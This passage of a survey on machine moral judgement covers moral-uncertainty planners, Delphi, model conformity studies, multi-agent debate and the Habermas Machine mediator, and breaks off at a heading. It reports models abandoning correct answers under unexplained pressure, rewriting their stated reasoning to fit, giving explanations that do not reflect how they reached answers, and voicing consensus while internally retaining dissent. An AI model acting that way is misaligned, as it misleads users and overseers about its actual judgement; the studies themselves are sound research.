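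Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in small simulated worlds based on trolley problems, dilemmas in which saving several people requires harming someone else. They report that moral uncertainty can restrain the extreme behaviour that comes from committing to a single theory. They also constructed cases in which Nash voting's two flaws led to seemingly unacceptable decisions. Variance voting avoided these flaws but was more easily affected by irrelevant options. They suspect that Arrow's theorem makes some such weakness unavoidable.

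In these experiments, the designers fixed the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest basing them on the designer's own beliefs or on a survey of stakeholders. These options differ because a theory that 60% of stakeholders accept isn't necessarily 60% likely to be true. An agent that used the survey would be dividing influence among stakeholders who disagree.

### Planning when the outcome is uncertain too

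An agent may also be unsure what its actions will lead to. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to deal with both kinds of uncertainty. The agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome and asks whether it would have reason to regret the decision.

Their test case concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house. In the simpler version, help will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

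Under a theory that counts every death equally, the expected number of deaths is 0.84 if Hal waits and 0.5 if he steals. If he waits and dies, there is reason for regret under this theory, because stealing could have turned out better and he could have known in advance that it had fewer expected deaths. If he steals and Carla dies, the outcome is terrible under this theory but the decision was sound, so there is no reason for regret. Under a theory concerned only with Carla, stealing would be objectionable, because waiting carried no risk for her.

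The planner looks for the plan with the lowest *non-acceptability*, which it calculates by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the number of objections that outcome raises to the plan, then adding the results. Stakeholders can also rank the moral theories, so that when two theories conflict over which plan is better, the higher-ranked one blocks the other's objections.

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer, 200-minute version of the dilemma. Every ten minutes, Hal has a 60% chance of dying if he has no insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance of dying if he has taken hers. Hal may be caught, and he can leave money for the insulin.

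| Theories the planner uses | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing, all ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, both above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

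Adding a ban on stealing didn't change the plan, but it more than doubled the non-acceptability. Kolker and colleagues say that non-acceptability falls partway back when Hal can justify the theft by paying. But in the last row, Carla's welfare also ranks below Hal's, which removes objections on her behalf, so the payment may not explain the whole drop.

The planner took less than a tenth of a second in these tests, but the number of possible histories can grow exponentially in larger problems. Kolker and colleagues recommend the current version only for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

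The rankings are also much cruder than credences. When Carla's welfare ranks higher, no benefit to Hal can justify any risk to her, so he has to stay at home and almost certainly die. When his welfare ranks higher, any chance of saving him justifies the risk to Carla. Stakeholders can't say that one theory is only somewhat more plausible than another. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have to treat the two theories as equals or follow the more probable one whenever they conflict, as it would if it followed only its favourite theory.

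## How well do language models judge moral questions?

Kolker and colleagues' planner could weigh Hal's theft only because people had written down the moral theories, ranked them and supplied the probabilities. A language model doesn't need these inputs. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which includes many judgements about how people behave, and then train it further on examples of good answers or on ratings of its own answers. Anyone can then describe a moral problem in ordinary words and get a verdict in seconds.

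The drawback of a language model is that nobody can look up its principles. The Jiminy advisor records which argument defeated which, but a language model's judgements depend on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that have no obvious moral meaning. Researchers mostly have to study the model's morality by asking it questions.

Further training can change a model's moral answers even if the training data contains no moral dilemmas. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on solutions to economic games about cooperation, trust and fair division. One learned the choices that maximise a player's own payoff, and the other learned choices that balance self-interest against a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

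The researchers then asked both versions about self-driving cars, and both favoured saving more lives. But the self-interested version was less willing to buy a car programmed to do this when family members were at risk, while the Kantian version gave the same answer whoever the passengers were. The original GPT-4o consistently put others ahead of itself. A model's moral outlook therefore depends partly on its developers' choices, including those made for other reasons.

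### Delphi

In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an early language model built specifically to judge everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements that crowdworkers made for earlier datasets. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues add in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) that these workers were mainly educated, white Americans.

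Delphi calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test how context changes its judgements. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's, but by the right amount only about three quarters of the time.

They also compared Delphi with general-purpose models on Norm Bank examples that Delphi had not seen in training.

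| Model | Answers that matched the crowdworkers' |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers need to teach morality to language models explicitly. But the GPT-3 results suggest that much of the gap between Delphi and the other models may come from Delphi's familiarity with how these crowdworkers tended to label things. A few examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points and put it ahead of GPT-4, a much stronger model that was given none. The examples can hardly have taught GPT-3 much morality, but they could have shown it the crowdworkers' labeling habits, which Delphi had learned from 1.7 million cases.

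Delphi also gave some terrible answers despite its high accuracy. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors to Delphi's public website easily got the model to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. It also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay. Within days the site added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to accept conditions before asking questions.

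Jiang and colleagues later measured Delphi's biases with about 8,000 statements that paired a human right with a group of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the rejections may therefore have reflected how the world treats poor people rather than how Delphi's crowdworkers thought it should, but failing to reliably tell these apart would still make Delphi a poor judge of rights.

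### The case against Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a system like Delphi would be "unsafe at any accuracy". Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi output "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral. It also judged situations from a single phrase, without information about who was involved or what had happened before.

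Critics object mainly that Delphi turns a description of people's moral views into a prescription. Its training data, the Norm Bank, records what some people think, and a survey researcher could use it to report their views. But when a user asks about a plan and Delphi replies "It's wrong", it judges the plan instead of reporting those views. A reply that most of a certain group of American crowdworkers disapproved would have been closer to a description.

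Talat and colleagues also reject the idea that averaging opinions brings a machine closer to moral truth. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be very accurate, but only because the ox has a weight that someone can check. They point out that majorities in parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma people, and a model trained on local opinion could learn those views. Societies have often corrected such views through dissent and debate. A model trained on the opinions of one moment leaves this process out, and people can't challenge its verdicts as they could a person's. Such a model also obscures who is responsible for its verdicts, since the crowdworkers had no control over how Delphi would use their answers.

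Talat and colleagues suggest instead treating AI like a seat belt, which makes people safer without understanding ethics. This approach works for a tool whose dangers its designers can foresee. It is less convincing when people ask a chatbot whether to tell a dying relative the truth. The developers have to decide how the chatbot should respond, and even a refusal is a moral choice if the person has nobody else to ask.

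Jiang and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They say that publishing the Norm Bank's judgements does not mean endorsing them, and that a model trained only on crowdsourced opinion will pick up the crowd's prejudices. They draw on John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's judgements about cases. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgements.

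Their hybrid version of Delphi is designed to do both. To judge "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", it rephrases the sentence and breaks it into parts. Delphi judges each part, and a set of ten written principles, including "do not kill", supplies further judgements. The program marks contradictions between the judgements, then searches for the most consistent combination. Here it discards Delphi's approval of "achieve a greater good" and returns a negative verdict. This resembles the division of labour that Greene and colleagues proposed, although the principles in this system can be outweighed because they serve as additional evidence rather than hard constraints.

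### Do larger models agree more with people?

Researchers have since moved from special-purpose systems to general language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on Moral Machine dilemmas, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. About 95% of the configurations dated from 2024 or 2025. Most judged 10,000 dilemmas each, but those that write out extended reasoning before answering judged 5,000.

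Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for each model, one for each factor in the original experiment, and treated them as a point in nine-dimensional space. The distance *D* from this point to the human average fell as the number of parameters *S* rose:

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

Making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21% (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained half of the variation in distance (*R*² = 0.50), and the larger models differed less from one another.

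Models with extended reasoning were closer to the human average, especially if they were small. According to Takemoto's fitted coefficients, reasoning reduced the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters but only about 9% for one with 100 billion. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, though their release dates were probably too close together to reveal a gradual trend. Larger models also tend to get more computing power and better training methods, so size may not be the only cause.

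### Closer to the average is not closer to right

Takemoto notes that the measure compares models' preferences with those of the Moral Machine's mostly Western participants, not with a universal moral standard. A model could therefore move closer to the participants by favoring high-status characters, as they did.

The measure can also penalise a defensible principle. People's AMCE for sparing the young was 0.49. A model that followed the German rule and ignored age would have an AMCE of 0 for this factor, so it would be at least 0.49 from the human average. A model that always spared the younger group would have an AMCE of 1 and be at least 0.51 away. The two models would get nearly the same score if they matched people on every other factor.

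A model also doesn't need to be very sophisticated to agree with the participants. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) trained a model with 104,000 parameters directly on Moral Machine choices. The smallest model in Takemoto's study had 270 million. The smaller model receives a list of characters instead of a written description, yet it predicted 77% of people's choices in dilemmas it had not seen. It also learned their biases. Adding a pregnant woman to a group raised the model's preference for sparing that group by 12 percentage points, while adding a criminal lowered it by 10 and adding a homeless person lowered it by 4.

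A worldwide average is an especially doubtful target for a model used in many countries, since no model can match the Eastern and Southern clusters at once. Takemoto warns that the relationship with model size might look different if researchers compared models with people in particular regions.

Delphi's answers changed with the country named in the question, but not reliably. Jiang and colleagues report that it called greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also called eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. Naming a country in the question therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will apply that country's norms.

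### Giving way to pressure

Members of a group try to change one another's minds, so a model that takes part in a collective decision should be able to tell a good correction from mere pressure. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 for this ability: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four sizes of Llama 3, a Mistral model and two Qwen3 models.

The models answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels one answer to each question as correct. The researchers then asked the questions again with a short, unexplained claim that experts, or most people, favoured a particular option. That option was sometimes the benchmark's answer and sometimes the other one.

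The researchers measured how often a model corrected a wrong answer after a helpful note and how often it abandoned a right answer after a misleading one. Ideally, the first figure would be high and the second low. The table shows some results for the most strongly worded notes.

| Model | Facts: corrected | Facts: abandoned | Morals: corrected | Morals: abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 6.4% | 15.3% | 13.1% |
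| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 33.4% | 62.4% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.8% | 8.3% | 12.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.3% | 26.6% | 39.7% | 36.0% |
| Average of all nine | 40.2% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 37.1% |

On factual questions, the nine models on average followed helpful notes more often than misleading ones, although three did the opposite. On moral questions, the two average rates were almost equal. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models cannot distinguish helpful moral pressure from misleading moral pressure.

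That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the models' original answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing. If a coin toss had decided which answer to each question counted as correct, the "right" and "wrong" answers would be two random halves of the same set. A note arguing against the model's answer would then succeed equally often in both halves, even if the model had excellent moral judgement.

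One of Kim and Flanigan's own checks makes this worry more serious. They repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer. Their counts of right and wrong answers for this subset imply that the models still matched the benchmark only about 51% of the time. When models agree with one another but match the answer key no better than chance, there may be a problem with the key, or with how the researchers turned the benchmark into two-option questions. GPT-4 had matched about 80% of the judgements in the Norm Bank, which draws partly on the same benchmark.

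The size of the effect is still worrying, whatever the right answers were, because a one-sentence note with no argument reversed more than a third of the models' moral answers on average. A group in Feffer and colleagues' voting game had to misreport its values in just the right direction to gain influence, but with some of these models a member could gain it just by claiming that the experts agreed with her.

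Kim and Flanigan also tried two changes to the instructions. Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer raised both average rates for moral questions to about 51%. Telling the models not to conform to outside opinion without evidence lowered the rates to about 16% and 17%. The second instruction would help against manipulation, but a model that follows it may also ignore a colleague who is right but hasn't explained why.

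### Do the stated reasons explain the verdict?

When a misleading note changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning often changed to match. Kim and Flanigan had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 such cases. On factual questions, about 35% of the explanations reached the correct conclusion before the model gave the wrong answer. On moral questions, only 16% did, and in about 82% the reasoning adopted the note's claim. In one explanation, the reason given for why staying up late to help one's boss was morally acceptable was that people commonly accept it at work. Someone who read only this explanation would not learn that the note had changed the answer.

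Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between the reasons models give and the choices they make, without pressuring the models, in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and collected more than 600 responses. Other language models then sorted the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those in the middle to social expectations and law, and those at the highest to general principles such as human rights.

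| Stage | Models' responses | Typical share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (punishment, self-interest, others' approval) | 4% | About 30% |
| 4 (law and social order) | 10% | About 50% |
| 5–6 (general principles) | 86% | About 20% |

Most models gave reasons that broadly matched their choices. But some, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the judges associated with lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and suspect that the models have learned to sound principled without reasoning from the principles.

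The suspicion is reasonable, but this is weak evidence for it. People can make the same choice for reasons that belong to different stages. A man may refuse to steal a drug because he fears prison or because he thinks a just society depends on respect for property. No human raters checked the classifications, and Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the judging models may favour principled-sounding language.

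They also find it suspicious that each model reasoned at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas. But a moral philosopher would probably also appeal to general principles in all six. A better test would change a morally important fact in a dilemma and check whether the verdict and the reasons changed together.

Even so, the two studies give reasons to distrust a model's account of itself. Kasat and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely produced reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers. This is a problem for any group that wants to compare its members' reasons instead of only counting their votes.

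### Who should mark the answers?

Most of these studies compare models with crowdworkers, website visitors or a benchmark. People can also assess the models' judgements directly. Kasat and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Garcia, Qian and Palminteri in which people preferred language models' moral judgements to human ones and were only modestly better than chance at telling which came from a machine.

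People may welcome a model's moral advice, but they might prefer it because it is fluent and sounds principled. Ethicists would be more likely to notice a bad argument in good prose. The Andersons used ethicists as judges to test GenEth, but its high score in a few narrow domains doesn't show how well a chatbot would answer an arbitrary moral question.

A model's agreement with ethicists is hard to interpret when the ethicists disagree with each other. A useful comparison would include several ethicists from different traditions, hide which answers came from a model, and score the verdicts separately from the explanations. Researchers could then tell whether a model had reached a conclusion that experts could defend or had only written a better explanation.

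## What happens when AI agents discuss a moral question together?

In a multi-agent debate, several language models, called agents, answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again, usually for a few rounds. Researchers have mainly used the method to improve accuracy on factual and reasoning problems. On moral questions, discussion can shift the agents' answers in one direction, even when all the agents are copies of the same model.

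### The same model, alone and in a group

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models on dilemmas in which someone harms one person to help more people. In some trials, a model judged the dilemma alone. In others, two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds. The researchers told them to work towards a consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Afterwards, each copy also gave a private judgement. The agents rated the decision to cause harm from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

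Some dilemmas were *personal*, meaning the harm was direct. In one, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and considers poisoning him. In the *impersonal* version, the doctor considers pressing a hospital override that will automatically end the patient's life.

Groups gave higher ratings than single agents, with an estimated effect of 0.31 overall and 0.594 for personal dilemmas. The effect for impersonal dilemmas was not significant. These estimates describe a change in odds, not points on the seven-point scale. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An estimate of β means that discussion multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by *e*^β, where *e* is about 2.718. For personal dilemmas, discussion multiplied those odds by *e*^0.594, or about 1.81.

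Suppose a model working alone gives a rating of 5 or more 20% of the time, so the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Discussion would raise the odds to 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.45, a probability of about 31%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

| | Estimate | Ratings of 5 or more, if 20% when alone |
|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas | 0.31 | 25% |
| Personal dilemmas | 0.594 | 31% |
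| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 36% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (groups of three only) | 31% |

A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean approval. In personal dilemmas, the average ratings from models answering alone ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the neutral rating of 4, so a group could give a higher rating and still rate the harm as unacceptable.

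A utilitarian might welcome the shift anyway, and further thought can improve a judgement. But one discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues published in full doesn't look like improvement. In the dilemma, a parent must choose which of two children an enemy doctor will kill in an experiment, and the doctor will kill both if the parent refuses. The two agents started with ratings of 2 and 3 and both ended at 6, and one then gave a 7 in private. Neither argued for a lower rating than the other's. After the first few messages they mostly repeated each other's points, and they cited the complexity of the case as a reason to go higher, although it is equally a reason to go lower. A single transcript can't show how common this is.

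### Why human groups shift, and why models might

Human groups show a similar shift. In an earlier experiment, Keshmirian and two colleagues had people judge dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. The group judgements were more utilitarian than the individual ones, but people's private views did not change. They had agreed to a verdict they didn't necessarily believe, which is closer to a compromise than a consensus in Zanetti's sense. People were also less stressed after deciding in a group, perhaps because they shared the responsibility.

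Keshmirian and colleagues take another explanation from *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, a study by Rokosz, Białek and colleagues. The study uses the CNI model from moral psychology, which estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and preference for inaction. It does this by comparing their answers to dilemmas in which the norm and the best outcome favour the same choice with their answers to dilemmas in which the two conflict. Human groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ from them in sensitivity to norms or preference for inaction.

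The language models had no common pattern. In the published abstract, Keshmirian and colleagues describe "diverse profiles", such as less sensitivity to norms or more impartiality between people. For example, GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only of actions that broke a norm to do the most good. Llama 3.3 groups became more accepting of those actions and of some decisions with the worst outcome.

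These explanations are much less certain than the shift itself. Averaged over the six models, the results resembled the human pattern, and some differences between models were barely significant despite the large number of comparisons. The evidence on impartiality is also confusing, because the preprint reports an overall increase but gives negative estimates for five of the six models. The researchers' conference poster gives GPT-4.1 an "impartial utilitarian profile", whereas the preprint describes it as an "exception handler" that normally follows rules.

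The main result is limited because the dilemmas were invented, all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the request for consensus may have caused some of the shift. The shift also depended on the kind of dilemma. In a separate set about harmful actions, groups of Qwen3 and QwQ became more accepting, groups of Qwen2.5 became less accepting, and the other three models did not change significantly.

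### Mixed groups and assigned roles

Unlike the members of most committees, copies of a model start with the same training and much the same opinions. For the poster, Keshmirian and colleagues also tried other combinations. Pairs of the same model again shifted towards accepting harm (an estimate of 0.29), pairs of different models shifted away from it (−0.30), and pairs of models of different sizes shifted towards it most strongly (1.40). Variety in a group therefore doesn't reliably prevent the shift, and its effect depends on how the models differ.

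The researchers also told some agents to reason as deontologists and others as utilitarians. Two deontologists became more utilitarian during their discussion (0.377). A deontologist and a utilitarian became less utilitarian on average (−0.323), although their average would have stayed about the same if they had met in the middle.

Keshmirian and colleagues suggest mixing moral frameworks to undo the shift when necessary. This could work, but it gives the designer a lot of control over the answer. A designer could make a hospital's panel of models more cautious by adding a deontological model, or bolder by choosing models of different sizes. Choosing the panel's members is therefore a moral decision, like choosing the voters in a kidney exchange.

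### Who speaks first

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked the posts that had divided human commenters most. The models could blame the person who posted, the other side, both or neither, or reply that they needed more information.

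In the first protocol, two models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Changed their first verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

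GPT-4.1 looks extremely stubborn here. It changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini.

In the second protocol, the models took turns, so the second speaker saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. When speaking second, GPT-4.1 immediately agreed with Claude in nearly 90% of cases, while Claude immediately agreed with GPT-4.1 in only about 40%.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates to separate these tendencies. The odds that GPT-4.1 would give a particular verdict rose 9.2-fold for each agent that had already given it in the same round. One such agent would raise a 50% chance to about 90%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or practically no effect, for Claude. Earlier speakers therefore influenced GPT-4.1 the most in the second protocol, even though it had been the model most resistant to changing its verdict in the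 first.

Speaking order could also affect the group's final decision, so whoever sets it can influence the verdict without making an argument. When all three models took turns, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, more than 70% of cases ended with a verdict that the person who posted was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

The researchers told the models that their main goal was to find the correct verdict and that they should not change their answers merely to agree. In a further test of the first protocol, the researchers gave consensus the same importance as correctness. The models then changed their verdicts more often but did not reach agreement more often.

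Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once and note that newer models, which reason at length before answering, may behave differently. They also tested an open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which changed its answer as rarely as GPT-4.1 when the models answered together but didn't conform when they took turns. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the order effect for each model.

### Reasons or imitation?

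Agreement is more valuable if agents reach it by comparing reasons, and there is some evidence that they do. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label the values, such as honesty or personal autonomy, in each explanation. In debates that started with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% in debates without consensus. Claude and Gemini often took up values that GPT-4.1 had mentioned first.

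But a model that changes its verdict has to explain the new one, and it may borrow the other model's reasons. Kim and Flanigan found that models' reasoning often changed to fit a misleading note that contained no argument. The order effects also suggest imitation. GPT-4.1 saw Claude's explanation in both protocols, but it usually agreed when it saw the explanation before answering and hardly ever changed its verdict when it saw it afterwards. If the quality of Claude's reasons had been decisive, the timing should have mattered much less.

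*Silent Dissent* (2026) uses two-step factual questions to look for imitation inside the models. A question might ask for the capital of the country where a painter was born, which depends on an intermediate fact, the country. After an agent gave in to a unanimous majority, the researchers checked whether its internal activity still represented the intermediate fact behind its original answer. In all four models it did, at least when the researchers hid or removed the agent's earlier answer. The agents may therefore agree less than their stated consensus suggests.

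Hiding the earlier answer also made one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, give in 89% of the time instead of 8%. GPT-4.1 may behave similarly, keeping a verdict it can see it has already given but following others when it has not yet given one.

This evidence has a gap, because a persuaded person can also remember her old view. To test whether the old fact still mattered, the researchers artificially strengthened its representation. This restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma. It is also unclear whether the finding applies to moral questions, which often have no single intermediate fact to look for.

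If imitation explains much of the agreement, debate should add little to a simple vote. Consistent with this, *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a finding by Choi and colleagues that debating agents were not significantly more accurate than agents answering separately when both groups' answers were combined in the same way. Some designers try to improve debates by filtering out answers the models have little confidence in. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns that these confidence measures are unreliable and may make blind conformity worse.

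### Panels that vote without talking

A designer can prevent imitation by having the models vote separately. Condorcet's jury theorem suggests that such a panel could be very reliable, but the theorem applies only if the models make their mistakes independently.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel contains about as much information as this number of independent judges:

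effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In the main test, the correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.391).

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of this quality should almost never all give the same wrong answer. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

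Other studies also find shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) calculates that its ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the frontier models, which were the most accurate, including between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports stronger correlations among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a basic design. Replacing weak judges with more accurate ones may therefore make the panel less independent.

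### Using a panel as a moral check

Suppose a hospital asks nine models whether a care robot may ring a nurse against a patient's wishes, and all nine approve. If their moral errors were as closely related as the errors in Kohli's test, the hospital would have little more than two independent opinions. Nobody knows whether moral errors are that closely related, because moral questions rarely have known correct answers. But Takemoto found that larger models differed less from one another on the Moral Machine's dilemmas, so there is no good reason to expect moral judgements to be more independent than factual ones. The models may agree because the answer is right, or because they learned from similar text and feedback.

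Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the judges share, and choosing the voting method before looking at new cases. For a moral panel, people would have to supply those examples, much as ethicists supplied the Andersons' training cases. The examples would reveal shared mistakes only on questions where those people were confident of the answer.

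If the hospital still wants the models to discuss the case, it should record each model's verdict before the discussion and repeat the discussion with different speaking orders. If the verdict changes with the order, that is a good reason to ask the staff and the patient. Even a consistent verdict is weak evidence that the robot should decide, because changing the order doesn't change what the models learned in training.

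## Can an AI mediator help people agree?

If a hospital's panel of models gives an unstable verdict, the staff and patient who take over still have to agree. A language model can mediate without judging the case, by drafting statements for them to accept, criticise or reject.

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a team led by Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system in experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

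### From private opinions to a group statement

The Habermas Machine mediates by communicating with each participant separately, so participants never talk to one another. In a typical round, about five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person has five minutes to write a short paragraph giving an opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 possible group statements.
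3. A second, smaller model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks one draft. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
6. Each person criticises the winner in private. The program writes revised statements, the participants rank them, and each person then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

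The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins, and a further rule picks the winner if none does. The method suits a language model because it prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five people want to lower the voting age, and the program has drafted three similar statements in favour and one against. Under plurality, the three supporters might each pick a different version, and the statement against would win with two votes. Under the Schulze method, every version in favour beats it three to two, so one of them wins.

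Using data from 2,473 earlier participants, the researchers trained the drafting model on statements that people had rated highly and the predicting model on people's rankings. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues attribute the high endorsement mostly to the simulated election in steps 3 and 4.

### The machine against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as the mediator. They trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

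This is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. These rounds also left out the criticism and revision, where a skilled mediator may help most. The machine wrote longer statements (an average of 126 words, compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

A separate set of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. In their summary, Tessler and colleagues also claim higher ratings for perceived fairness, but the detailed results are less clear. The judges thought the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

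Criticism improved the statements. In three further experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Another experiment tested whether they did so only because they had put work into it. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements, and participants ranked those statements higher.

### Did the groups become less divided?

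Participants rated their own position on each issue before and after the session. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. Winning over a single dissenter in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average effect was about as large as if this had happened in one group in five. In one experiment, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

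When 372 people in a comparison experiment read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not rise, so exposure to other views was not enough. But they couldn't question or answer one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation. Groups also converged in rounds where a human mediator had beaten the machine, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that the private mediation may matter more than the AI.

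### How much weight did minorities get?

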